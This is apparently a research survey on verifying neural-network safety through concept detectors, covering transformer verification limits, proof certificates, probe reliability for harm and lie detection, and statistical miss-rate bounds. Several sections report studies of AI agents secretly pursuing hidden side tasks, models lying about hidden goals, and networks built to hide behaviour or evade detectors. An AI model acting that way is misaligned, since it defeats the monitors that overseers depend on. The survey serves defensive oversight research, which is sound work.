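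Cutting the network late reduces the computation the proof needs, but leaves the whole encoder to be covered by the evidence that the activations track the concept. If only one weighted sum and an output function remain after the cut, a formula can replace the solver, as with the harm classifiers of Kezins and colleagues. But the last activations mainly encode what the network is about to do, so a detector trained on them may learn to recognise "about to steer right" instead of "the road bends right". The proof would then show only that the network does not steer left when it is about to steer right, which is nearly a tautology.

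Cutting the network at an early layer gives the verifier more of the network to check and makes the detector harder to build. Layers near the input of an image network mostly represent edges and textures, and a simple detector can't recognise a bend from those. A deep detector adds layers that the verifier must also check. At the earliest possible cut, the detector reads pixels, and Xie and colleagues could verify such a detector only on very small images.

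Memory also limits how early the cut can be. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that standard bound propagation must hold the weights and its own tables of coefficients on one graphics processor. A test network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons needed about 27 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two processors halved this, but the same method loosened the bounds in deeper networks. Another method divided only the weights, which left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34–39%.

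In a language model, the size of the head's input depends on whether any attention layers remain after the cut. An attention layer updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, so a head that contains one needs the vectors of all the tokens it can attend to. In GPT-2 small, that means 768 numbers for each token of the prompt. If the cut comes after the last attention layer, a head that reads only the final token needs 768 numbers in total.

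### How far verifiers of transformers have got

Researchers in 2026 mostly verify transformers by allowing small changes to the embedding of one input and proving that the output stays the same. If a transformer is cut at an early layer, its head would have the same kinds of layers as the transformers in this work, so these results indicate which heads a verifier could handle.

Attention causes most of the difficulty. For each pair of tokens, the layer multiplies a query vector from one token by a key vector from the other to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that the multiplication is the hard part. When the query can vary and the tokens range over boxes, finding the worst case for an attention head (one of several parallel units in the layer) is NP-hard even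 with two tokens. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, no efficient method can even approximate the worst case reliably, assuming P ≠ NP. With a fixed query, the exact worst case is quick to compute.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds on these products. They verified sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and 512 numbers per token, as well as the four-layer TinyBERT, against changes to a single word. On six-layer models, they could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as with the earlier method. Image models are also hard to verify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found an exact way to bound softmax given only a range for each score. They tested it on a small attention network that reads an MNIST digit as 16 patches. For pixel changes of up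 to 0.02, they certified 12.9% of the correctly classified images, compared with 3.3% using standard bounds.

Zhang and colleagues worked on the largest models:

| Model | Parameters | What they checked | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | not stated | sentiment label | 95% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | next token, against the 20 likeliest | 90% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | next token, against the whole vocabulary | 40% |
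| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | which token a second-layer attention head attends to most | 41% |

The GPT-2 medium check took about 45 minutes per example. A search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91% of those cases could be true, so the method missed more than half of them.

The results that span several layers are not strictly proofs. Zhang and colleagues replace the layers with a linear approximation. To bound its error, they estimate it by sampling and multiply the estimate by 1.5 for BERT-tiny or 2 for GPT-2. An attack on 450 test cases found no false certificate, which is good empirical evidence but not a proof. They also have a bound that needs no sampling, but on a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

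The sets in these checks are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues put their usual radii at 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token change, so the set contains no text other than the original. A region for "harmful request" must cover thousands of different prompts, over which attention scores vary widely, and Ataei found every method loose under those conditions. The largest model in the table is over 20 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model that Kezins and colleagues tested. For a language model in 2026, a strict proof over a useful region therefore probably requires a cut after the last attention layer.

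### What can be wrong with a proof

Solvers work with rounded numbers and stop when they are close enough. In a preliminary run on artificial attention heads, Ataei found that the solver's upper bound was below a value the head could actually reach in 230 of 60,154 cases. The errors were at most 0.00066, but even an error that small makes the bound invalid. Ataei fixes this by using the solver's approximate answer to compute a new bound that is valid however inaccurate that answer is, then adding an allowance for rounding. On GPT-2, this typically loosened the bound by only two parts in ten million. Many published results lack this protection. For example, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove their method sound in exact arithmetic but ran their main experiments in ordinary floating point.

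Bugs are a larger worry, as the wrong answers in the 2026 competition showed. Proof-producing verifiers address this by giving a certificate with each UNSAT answer, which a small separate program can check. The steering example has a very short one. Write its three constraints so that each has a "≥":

- z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1 (the detector accepts)
- −z₂ ≥ −1.5 (the activation lies in S)
- −z₁ + 2z₂ ≥ 1 (the steering is unsafe)

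Adding the three constraints cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false, so no activation can satisfy all three. The certificate is the list of multipliers for the constraints, here 1, 1 and 1. Anyone can check it without trusting the program that found it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions, and proves that when constraints on d variables contradict each other, at most d + 1 of the constraints are needed to show it. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one certificate grows only in proportion to its size.

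A real proof needs such a certificate for every branch of the search, and there may be a great many branches. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these proofs take up a lot of memory and that the verifier has to switch off any optimisation the proof format does not support. Its remedy is to prove the property for a simpler network, then prove that the simpler network's possible outputs include all those of the original. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, instead remove unnecessary steps from a finished proof. This made proofs 37–82% smaller and 30–88% faster to check, but added 7–20% to the verifier's running time. Producing proofs seems practical for heads of the size that a late cut leaves.

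A certificate applies to the network as the query describes it, and the deployed network may differ. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed one uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, but (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Somebody who wants to hide a behaviour can build a network that shows it only in certain deployment environments, and verifying with greater precision would not reveal it.

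Cutting the network reduces this problem. When S comes from data, the proof covers every vector in S, however the encoder computed it, so rounding in the encoder cannot invalidate the proof. The effects of that rounding will show up when engineers test the concept link, provided they use the deployed encoder. Rounding in the head can invalidate the proof, but a margin helps. In the steering example, the value never falls below −0.5 and only −1 is unsafe, so small rounding errors do not matter. A margin protects much less well against a head built to exploit rounding.

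A correct proof about the deployed head can still be vacuous. In the simplest case, the detector accepts nothing in S, so the proof covers no activations. An engineer can check for this by removing the "unsafe output" constraint and running the solver again, which will still return UNSAT if the proof is vacuous in this way. In the steering example, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0 satisfies the remaining constraints, so the proof covers at least one activation. This check does not show whether real inputs produce the activations in S, and a region that contains a single training image would pass. To measure how often they do, engineers have to run the encoder on fresh examples of the concept and count how many produce activations in S that the detector accepts.

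## The concept link: what it claims and how it is tested

Counting how many fresh examples of a concept the detector accepts is informative only if somebody has decided correctly which inputs are examples. The concept link is a single statement in the safety argument, but it rests on several claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. For a language model with a detector for harmful requests, the claims are that:

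- people agree on which requests are harmful;
- the labelled requests have the right labels and resemble the full range of harmful and harmless requests;
- the detector agrees with the labels on further requests of the same kind;
- the detector is still right about new kinds of request;
- the model's output depends on what the detector reads.

### Whether people agree on the concept

To measure agreement, researchers ask several people to label the same items independently. Casadio and colleagues ran a small study of this kind because their verification method depended on it. In their system, a ready-made language model computes a sentence's embedding, and a small classifier uses the embedding to decide whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A second version recognises medical questions. The embedding corresponds to the activation and the classifier to the head.

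To get regions for the verifier, the researchers generated variants of each question and drew a box around the variants' embeddings. They made some variants with simple rules, such as deleting a character or repeating a word, and others by having the chatbot Vicuna rephrase the question. The box is a sensible region for robot questions only if the variants are still robot questions.

Two annotators checked whether variants kept the original sentence's label, using 290 pairs of an original and a variant. They accepted 85–98% of the labels on variants made by rules and 70–88% of those on Vicuna's rephrasings, depending on the dataset and the annotator. Their agreement on which labels were still correct was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

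That score probably makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Both annotators answered "yes" for most variants, and when ratings vary so little, a few disagreements can lower the score a lot. The annotators also coded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, so a correlation treats "unsure" as further from "yes" than "no" is. Still, on Vicuna's medical rephrasings one annotator accepted 88% of the labels and the other 74%, so they disagreed on at least 14% of the sentences.

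Some of the difficulty lies in the concept itself. One original sentence in the robot dataset ends "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", and its variant reads "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators thought the two were close in meaning but that the label did not carry over to the variant. Casadio and colleagues also ask whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine when asked about its favourite food.

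Disagreement between annotators limits how small a miss rate anyone can establish. If two careful annotators label 14% of a group of sentences differently, nobody can use that group to show a miss rate of 1%, because the result depends on whose labels are used. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, since annotators can make the same mistake.

Researchers have to define some concepts before anyone can label examples of them. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid "deception", which usually involves intent, and train detectors for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They define a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie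 Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead define the model's beliefs as whatever its default assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose a document in the conversation gives the wrong year for a famous event, and the model states the right year. Read literally, Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition counts this as a knowing falsehood because it contradicts the evidence in the conversation (they accept that a knowing falsehood can be true). Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the statement is honest. A proof about what a model does when it lies would therefore cover different statements depending on which definition was used to label the data.

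### Whether the labelled data represent the concept

Labels can be wrong even when the definition is clear. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their detectors on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. They built about three quarters of it from existing datasets by adding a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an answer that is either honest or false. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on how often Claude Fable 5 disagreed with them when given the definition. A perfect detector would therefore appear wrong on about 0.74% of the transcripts, unless people rechecked each disagreement. The estimate misses any mistakes that Claude shares with the labels.

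Correctly labeled examples may still cover only part of the concept. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced FIBS so that neither a transcript's length nor its number of messages predicts the label. But only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning by the model, and most of the settings are simple and unlike real use. Other models wrote nearly all of the text, so the detector mostly learns from activations that the model under test produces while reading lies it did not write.

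In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), GPT-4o classified responses as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and the experiments left out the ambiguous ones. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a deployed system would probably have higher error rates because it would also have to handle ambiguous responses, which are harder to classify.

Automatic quality checks are cheaper than annotators but can be circular. Casadio and colleagues tried discarding variants whose embeddings were too far from the original sentence's. This check relies on the encoder placing similar sentences close together, which is part of what is in doubt. Results from three encoders differed by up to 15 percentage points, and most encoders kept a larger share of variants than the annotators' judgements of meaning justified.

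### A verified region that contains the wrong sentences

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for any mismatch between a region of embeddings and the sentences it is supposed to represent. A region for robot questions contains vectors that match no sentence, and it may also contain sentences with a different meaning that the encoder has placed close by. The encoder does not run backwards, so nobody can list the sentences in a region. Researchers can only embed many sentences and check which ones fall inside it.

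Casadio and colleagues did this for several shapes of region, using newly generated variants of the robot and medical questions. They also counted the regions for which a verifier could prove that the classifier gives the right label to every vector inside.

| Region | Robot: regions proved | Robot: variants inside a region | Medical: regions proved | Medical: variants inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
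| Tiny cube around each question (±0.005) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Larger cube around each question (±0.05) | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around each question and its variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for all questions, shrunk to exclude other sentences | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The tiny cubes gave the most proofs, but in the medical dataset they contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. Boxes drawn around variants did better than cubes of similar volume, so the shape of a region matters as well as its size. Training the classifier against worst-case points inside the boxes helped further. In later experiments with Vicuna's rephrasings, the verifier proved at most 21.9% of the robot boxes and 73.5% of the medical ones.

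To measure how often sentences of the wrong class fall inside the regions, they introduce embedding error, the percentage of regions that contain at least one tested sentence from another class. It was zero in all the medical experiments. For robot questions it was above zero in five experiments, with a maximum of 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 regions. In that experiment, 101 of the 40,270 tested sentences from the other class fell in those 3 regions.

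The embedding of the sentence "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person" lies in a region for robot questions, and the verifier proved that the classifier labels every vector in that region as a robot question. If the sentence is not a robot question, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it. The proof is still correct, because it covers only how the classifier labels vectors, not what sentences mean.

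A value of 0.09% is small, but the measure has several weaknesses. The count seems to include only regions that passed verification, about 744 in this experiment, and 3 of 744 is 0.4%. The measure also depends on which sentences the researchers test, and testing more sentences can only raise it. A region that contains almost no sentences gets a perfect score. Some of the errors may come from debatable labels, though. The robot dataset labels "are robot you you a" as not a robot question because it is ungrammatical, although it is nearly the same as a scrambled version of a real one.

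For a filter that has to catch every robot question, embedding error also measures the less dangerous mistake. A sentence inside the region that is not a robot question causes a false alarm, and Casadio and colleagues accept that the chatbot may sometimes disclose its identity, or decline to answer, unnecessarily. If the region were supposed to contain only safe sentences, a dangerous sentence inside it would be a serious failure, because the system would treat it as verified safe.

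For the robot filter, the important figure is the share of robot questions outside the proved regions, where the proofs do not apply. In the same experiment, 78.3% of the variants of robot questions fell outside, compared with 29% for medical questions. The classifiers recognised about 94–95% of variants, so the regions account for most of the loss.

### How well the detector fits the labels

Evidence for a detector's fit usually comes from its error on labelled examples kept out of training. Mangal and colleagues' detector is harder to test because errors can come from both CLIP's representation of a concept such as "wheels" and the linear map from the classifier's activations to CLIP's.

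They found that the map explained 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's activations on test images. They treat this as a good alignment, but show images where it fails. For one photograph of a plane, the classifier answers "ship" and CLIP correctly answers "plane". When they mapped the classifier's activation into CLIP's space and read off the answer there, they got "ship". The map had carried over the classifier's mistake, although CLIP was supposed to supply an independent judgement of the picture.

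Mangal and colleagues then tested the detector as a whole. For each class of image, they measured how often it ranked concepts sensibly, for example by finding wheels more strongly present than ears in pictures of trucks. The rates for trucks were consistently high, except in comparisons involving text. This test is easy to run because it needs no labels for the concepts in each image. But a detector that had only learned to tell vehicles from animals would also pass, without recognising wheels. Their dataset labels such attributes image by image, so they could have tested the detector more directly, for example on trucks whose wheels are out of sight.

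They state that their verification is sound only relative to the map's reading of each concept, and that they would not attempt a proof for a concept that CLIP represents poorly. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) points out that captions bring in the ambiguity of language. "Circle" and "octagon" are similar terms for shapes that look only slightly different, but the difference matters for recognising a stop sign. The paper also notes that the method reads concepts from one layer, although simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers.

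Xie and colleagues avoid captions by using a separately trained network as the specification. That network is also a learned detector, so it needs its own evidence that it tracks the concept. They suggest that researchers could share such networks in public repositories, or that regulators and testing bodies could supply them as references. An official stop-sign network would settle whose definition of a stop sign counts, but every proof that relied on it would have the same gaps.

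The same method can express a much broader concept, "images like the training data". Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually does so badly for unfamiliar images. They used a verifier to check whether a classifier is always confident when the autoencoder reproduces an image well, and it found a counterexample for every network. Someone would have to inspect each counterexample to decide whether the classifier is at fault or the autoencoder has reproduced an image well even though it is nothing like the training data.

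For language models, the detector is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Researchers mostly report its quality as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of the concept higher than a random example without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a poor guide to the miss rate, which also depends on the threshold above which the probe reports the concept.

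*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when false alarms must be rare. Its probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe read one model's activations while that model processed another model's transcripts, which may have weakened the signal. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found a similar weakness. Its best probe, trained on synthetic conversations, caught 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% false alarms, and the best language model it tried as a monitor caught 55%.

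An engineer who wants a two-part guarantee would choose an acceptable miss rate, set the threshold to meet it, and accept the resulting false alarms. AUROC does not give the number of false alarms at that threshold, and too many will make the proof fail.

### Whether the fit holds on new kinds of input

A probe can do well on held-out data by learning something else that accompanies the concept in the dataset. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors of malicious requests had learned trigger words and typical instruction patterns, and that simple methods based on short sequences of words performed about as well. When such a method matches the probe's score on a test, a high score on that test is no evidence that the probe detects harmfulness.

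Other harm probes do detect something beyond the words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On OR-Bench, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are benign. An engineer could not prove that a helpful model refuses whenever such a probe detects harm, because the model would answer many of those benign prompts, and each answer would be a counterexample.

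Tsatsos also found that probes trained on four base models still worked, without changes, on a reasoning model and a chat model derived from each. This suggests that some of the evidence for a concept link could carry over to a successor in the same family, but the proof would not, because the head would have new weights.

A stricter test keeps an entire dataset out of training and evaluates the probe on it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, did this for 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat. They cite earlier work in which detectors of malicious input scored 8 to 16 AUROC points lower (on a 100-point scale) under this test than on ordinary held-out data.

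David and Fomin also found that probes are sensitive to text unrelated to the request. Adding an instruction to classify the message raised the average score by up to about 4 points, even when the instruction named the classes "A" and "B" and did not mention harm. But an instruction to read the message carefully cut the score on one benchmark from 83 to 63. We should therefore assume that a measured miss rate applies only to the exact prompt format tested. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect true harmfulness.

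For lie detection, von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate falsehood from things that usually accompany it. They asked three language models questions under a normal assistant prompt and under prompts that assigned a persona, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 responses in which the assistant told the truth and the persona contradicted it. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But a probe could do this by detecting the persona prompt, which came before every false answer and no true one.

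They removed this clue by placing the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe had to prefer "(13)" to "[11]". The AUROC scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B were:

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
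|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new training set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score near zero means the probe ranked the answers in almost exactly the wrong order. These probes had apparently learned to treat obedience as honesty, and the one with the most training data did worst on this test. The new probe did better because its training set included questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly. Von Klinski and colleagues say its perfect score on the formatting test is no surprise, because they designed the training data to remove this confusion. Its score on the personas is better evidence, because the probe was never trained on them.

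Passing every known test of this sort is still not enough to show that a probe tracks its concept. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two others like it, yet scored 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Some factor that those tests did not cover caused the failure, and the researchers do not know what it was.

Other work also finds that probes transfer between some kinds of lie and not others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases where the user expects a lie and the truth goes against the request. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that matching the probe's prompt to the type of deception raised AUROC by 0.108 on average. It recommends narrow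 probes over a universal one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. Narrow probes make the concept link easier to support, but a proof that uses one covers only the type of deception the probe targets.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who argue that earlier probes had too little capacity and too narrow a training set. They trained larger probes on FIBS and tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of these scenarios, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. More training data improved the results.

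In another test, two models denied having a certain hidden goal, which only one of them had. The transcripts looked the same, so only the activations could show which denial was a lie. The probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms, using thresholds set on data like its training data, as a real system would have to. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting.

This is an advance, and it shows that probes can do more than recognise suspicious words, but it does not provide a general lie detector. To score an agent's actions, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a follow-up question and read the activations at the answer. They used a different question for each test environment, and in one they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task because broader questions gave false alarms. A 94% detection rate also means a 6% miss rate, which is high for a safety guarantee.

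Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. The probe trained on 129,776 replies still confused obedience with honesty, and a much simpler training set that separated the two fixed the problem. Engineers who rely on a probe should therefore report its miss rate separately for each kind of input and name the kinds they haven't tested, since a confidence interval covers only the population the test inputs came from. Deliberately optimising against a detector can also break the concept link.

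### Whether the output depends on what the detector reads

A detector may find information in the activations that the rest of the network never uses. To test for this, researchers change the activations along the direction that the detector reads and see whether the output changes.

In the steering experiments of Tran and colleagues, for example, most attacks succeeded less often after steering, so the model's output depends on what their barrier function measures. But this does not show that the function measures harmfulness. It might mainly measure something like whether the model is about to refuse, which would also explain why the model refused more harmless prompts under stronger steering.

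Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, make the same criticism of older interventions on image networks. Switching a neuron off shows whether the network relies on it, but not whether it represents the concept a researcher has assigned to it. Their method instead uses an image generator to make new pictures of the proposed concept, then measures how often the neuron responds strongly to them. For one neuron, existing pictures suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of the coat activated it 98% of the time, and those of the beards only 26%.

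On average, generated pictures of the concepts that Ji and colleagues proposed for neurons in a ResNet-50 image classifier activated those neurons 86% of the time, against 58% for the best earlier method. In the two-part argument, the other 14% are misses, at least for generated pictures. The test does not measure false alarms because it uses only pictures of the proposed concept, so a neuron that responded to every furry animal would score high for "curly dense coat".

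The bound γ + δ holds whatever the head uses to decide, so it does not require this last claim. But what the head uses affects whether a proof is possible. Suppose the detector reads only the neuron z₁, the head reads only z₂, and S is a box. Then every value of z₂ that S allows can occur with a value of z₁ that the detector accepts. The detector's condition therefore does not restrict the head's input, and the proof succeeds only if the head is safe on the whole box.

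Dependence does matter for claims about a network's reasons. A proof of the truck property from Mangal and colleagues shows only that the answer "truck" and stronger wheels than ears occur together throughout the region. A network that recognised trucks by their background could also satisfy the property if the detector found wheels wherever that background appeared. To tell whether the network relied on the wheels or the background, somebody would have to change only the wheels, in either the image or the activation, and check whether the answer changed.

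## What test samples can support, and what the proof adds to them

Engineers test the concept link by counting misses in a labelled sample. Suppose they collect n images of right bends and the detector accepts all of them. If its true miss rate is p and the images are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. If the miss rate were any higher, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one miss. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 images and 0.1% for 3,000.

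Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk, in what *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls a seminal discussion. If the sample does contain misses, the same reasoning gives a higher bound:

| Misses found | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 3,000 inputs |
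|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 0.77% | 0.26% |

The 95% describes how often the method gives a valid bound. The probability that this particular detector's miss rate lies below 0.1% also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

Showing that a rate is small takes a large sample. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether language models give harmful answers. If a model answers none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench harmfully, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is 0.57%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined. A test with no harmful answers also does little to distinguish between similar rates. A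 model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59% of the time, compared with 77% for a model with half that rate.

If 20% of images show a right bend, a miss rate of 0.1% makes γ 0.02% in the end-to-end bound. Measuring δ takes no labels, so engineers can use far more images for it. If 3 million images all produce activations in S, δ is at most 0.0001%. Each of these bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence in the sum, engineers can allow each bound a 2.5% chance of error, which raises 3/n to 3.7/n.

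### What the bound takes for granted

The rule of three holds only if the test inputs are independent, come from the same source as the inputs the model receives in use, are correctly labeled, and were not used to build the detector or the region.

Camera images are rarely independent. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 120 bends, with 25 images of each. If the detector either catches all 25 images of a bend or misses all 25, the sample is equivalent to only 120 independent images, and the bound is about 2.5% instead of 0.1%. For weaker dependence, Kaur divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a standard correction in which m is the number of inputs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the bound rises to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends computing the reported interval from a statistical model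 of the clusters.

The unit of counting matters for the same reason. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. Kaur calculates that this puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. The published figures aren't enough to calculate the rate per response.

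Wrong labels can hide misses. If labellers do not recognise an indirectly worded request as harmful, it never enters the sample of harmful requests, so a detector's failure to catch it is not counted. If 1% of harmful requests are of this kind and the detector misses all of them, its true miss rate is at least 1%, even if it catches all 100,000 requests in the sample.

Finding enough examples of a rare concept is itself difficult. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, engineers have to look through about 3 million requests to find 3,000 harmful ones. If they used the detector to find them, they couldn't measure how often it misses harmful requests, because the sample would contain only requests it flagged.

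Reusing test data weakens the bound too. Suppose a team tests 20 detectors on 100 inputs each, and each detector has a true miss rate of 3%. Each has about a 5% chance of showing no misses, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. A team that planned to choose among 20 detectors could correct for this by using 6/n instead of 3/n. Developers may also adjust a system specifically to pass, a case that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers. Lowering the threshold of a single finished detector until it accepts all n test inputs does not weaken the bound, because the chance that more than a share p of new inputs score below the lowest of n scores is still (1 − p)ⁿ. Retraining the detector on the inputs it missed does weaken the bound, so the team then needs a fresh sample.

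### When the source of inputs changes

A bound measured on motorway images can be extended to another source if the two sources are known to be similar. The usual measure of difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any single event. "The detector misses this input" is such an event, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + total variation distance.

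Suppose 95% of right bends on a new route look like the old ones and 5% are in tunnels, which the old data did not include. The distance is then at most 5%, so a miss rate of 0.1% on the old data gives a bound of 5.1% on the new route. This bound covers the case where the detector misses every bend in a tunnel.

Usually nobody knows the distance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves this inequality for the false alarms of a tool that screens for AI-written text, and notes that a small sample from the new source does not give a justified limit on the distance. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports the general result that no finite sample is enough for arbitrary sources. For example, two collections of photographs of the same road will have no image in common, so the samples alone cannot show whether their sources are identical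 or entirely different.

The inequality is also pessimistic. It allows for misses on any set of inputs, as *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) points out, although a given type of detector may be unable to fail so arbitrarily. The inequality further assumes that the concept has not changed. If people on the new source would label some of the same inputs differently, the bound needs an extra term for the share of inputs on which the labels differ.

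With no justified limit on the distance, a clean test gives no bound for the new source. Kaur explains that the failures could all come from one kind of input that the test almost never includes but users send almost all the time. Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one text-similarity scale, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the queries. Because the queries are ordinary ones, the gap does not measure how close the benchmarks are to real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

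A change in how often the concept occurs is much easier to handle than a change in which inputs have it. If right bends become more common but look the same as before, the miss rate doesn't change, and γ grows in proportion to the number of bends. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when their error rate is certifiably low. When the mix of request types changed, reweighting the old data brought precision back from 0.753 to 0.935, although the system then answered fewer requests. When the correct answers changed and the requests did not, the inputs carried no sign of the change. Within 2,000 checks, monitoring detected a 2.5% change of this kind in only 11.3% of cases. The monitor that watches for activations outside S would also miss this kind of change, since unchanged inputs produce unchanged activations.

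The safest course is to collect and label a new sample from the new source. Engineers may also need a separate sample for each condition. TaxiNet, the taxiing network described earlier, performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), so a single rate averaged over both would not describe its performance in either.

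### When somebody chooses the inputs

A miss rate measured on test samples, however low, does not bound what an attacker can do, because the attacker may send only inputs that would be missed. The total variation distance between the test distribution and the attacker's distribution can then be close to 1, and the inequality above allows a miss rate of 100%.

An attacker also benefits from repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts a clean test record can cover when a task has several steps. In its example, a dangerous task has four steps, and testers start an AI agent from each step ten times and it never succeeds. The testers want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within a given number of attempts. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record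 supports this claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the record supports it for only 10.

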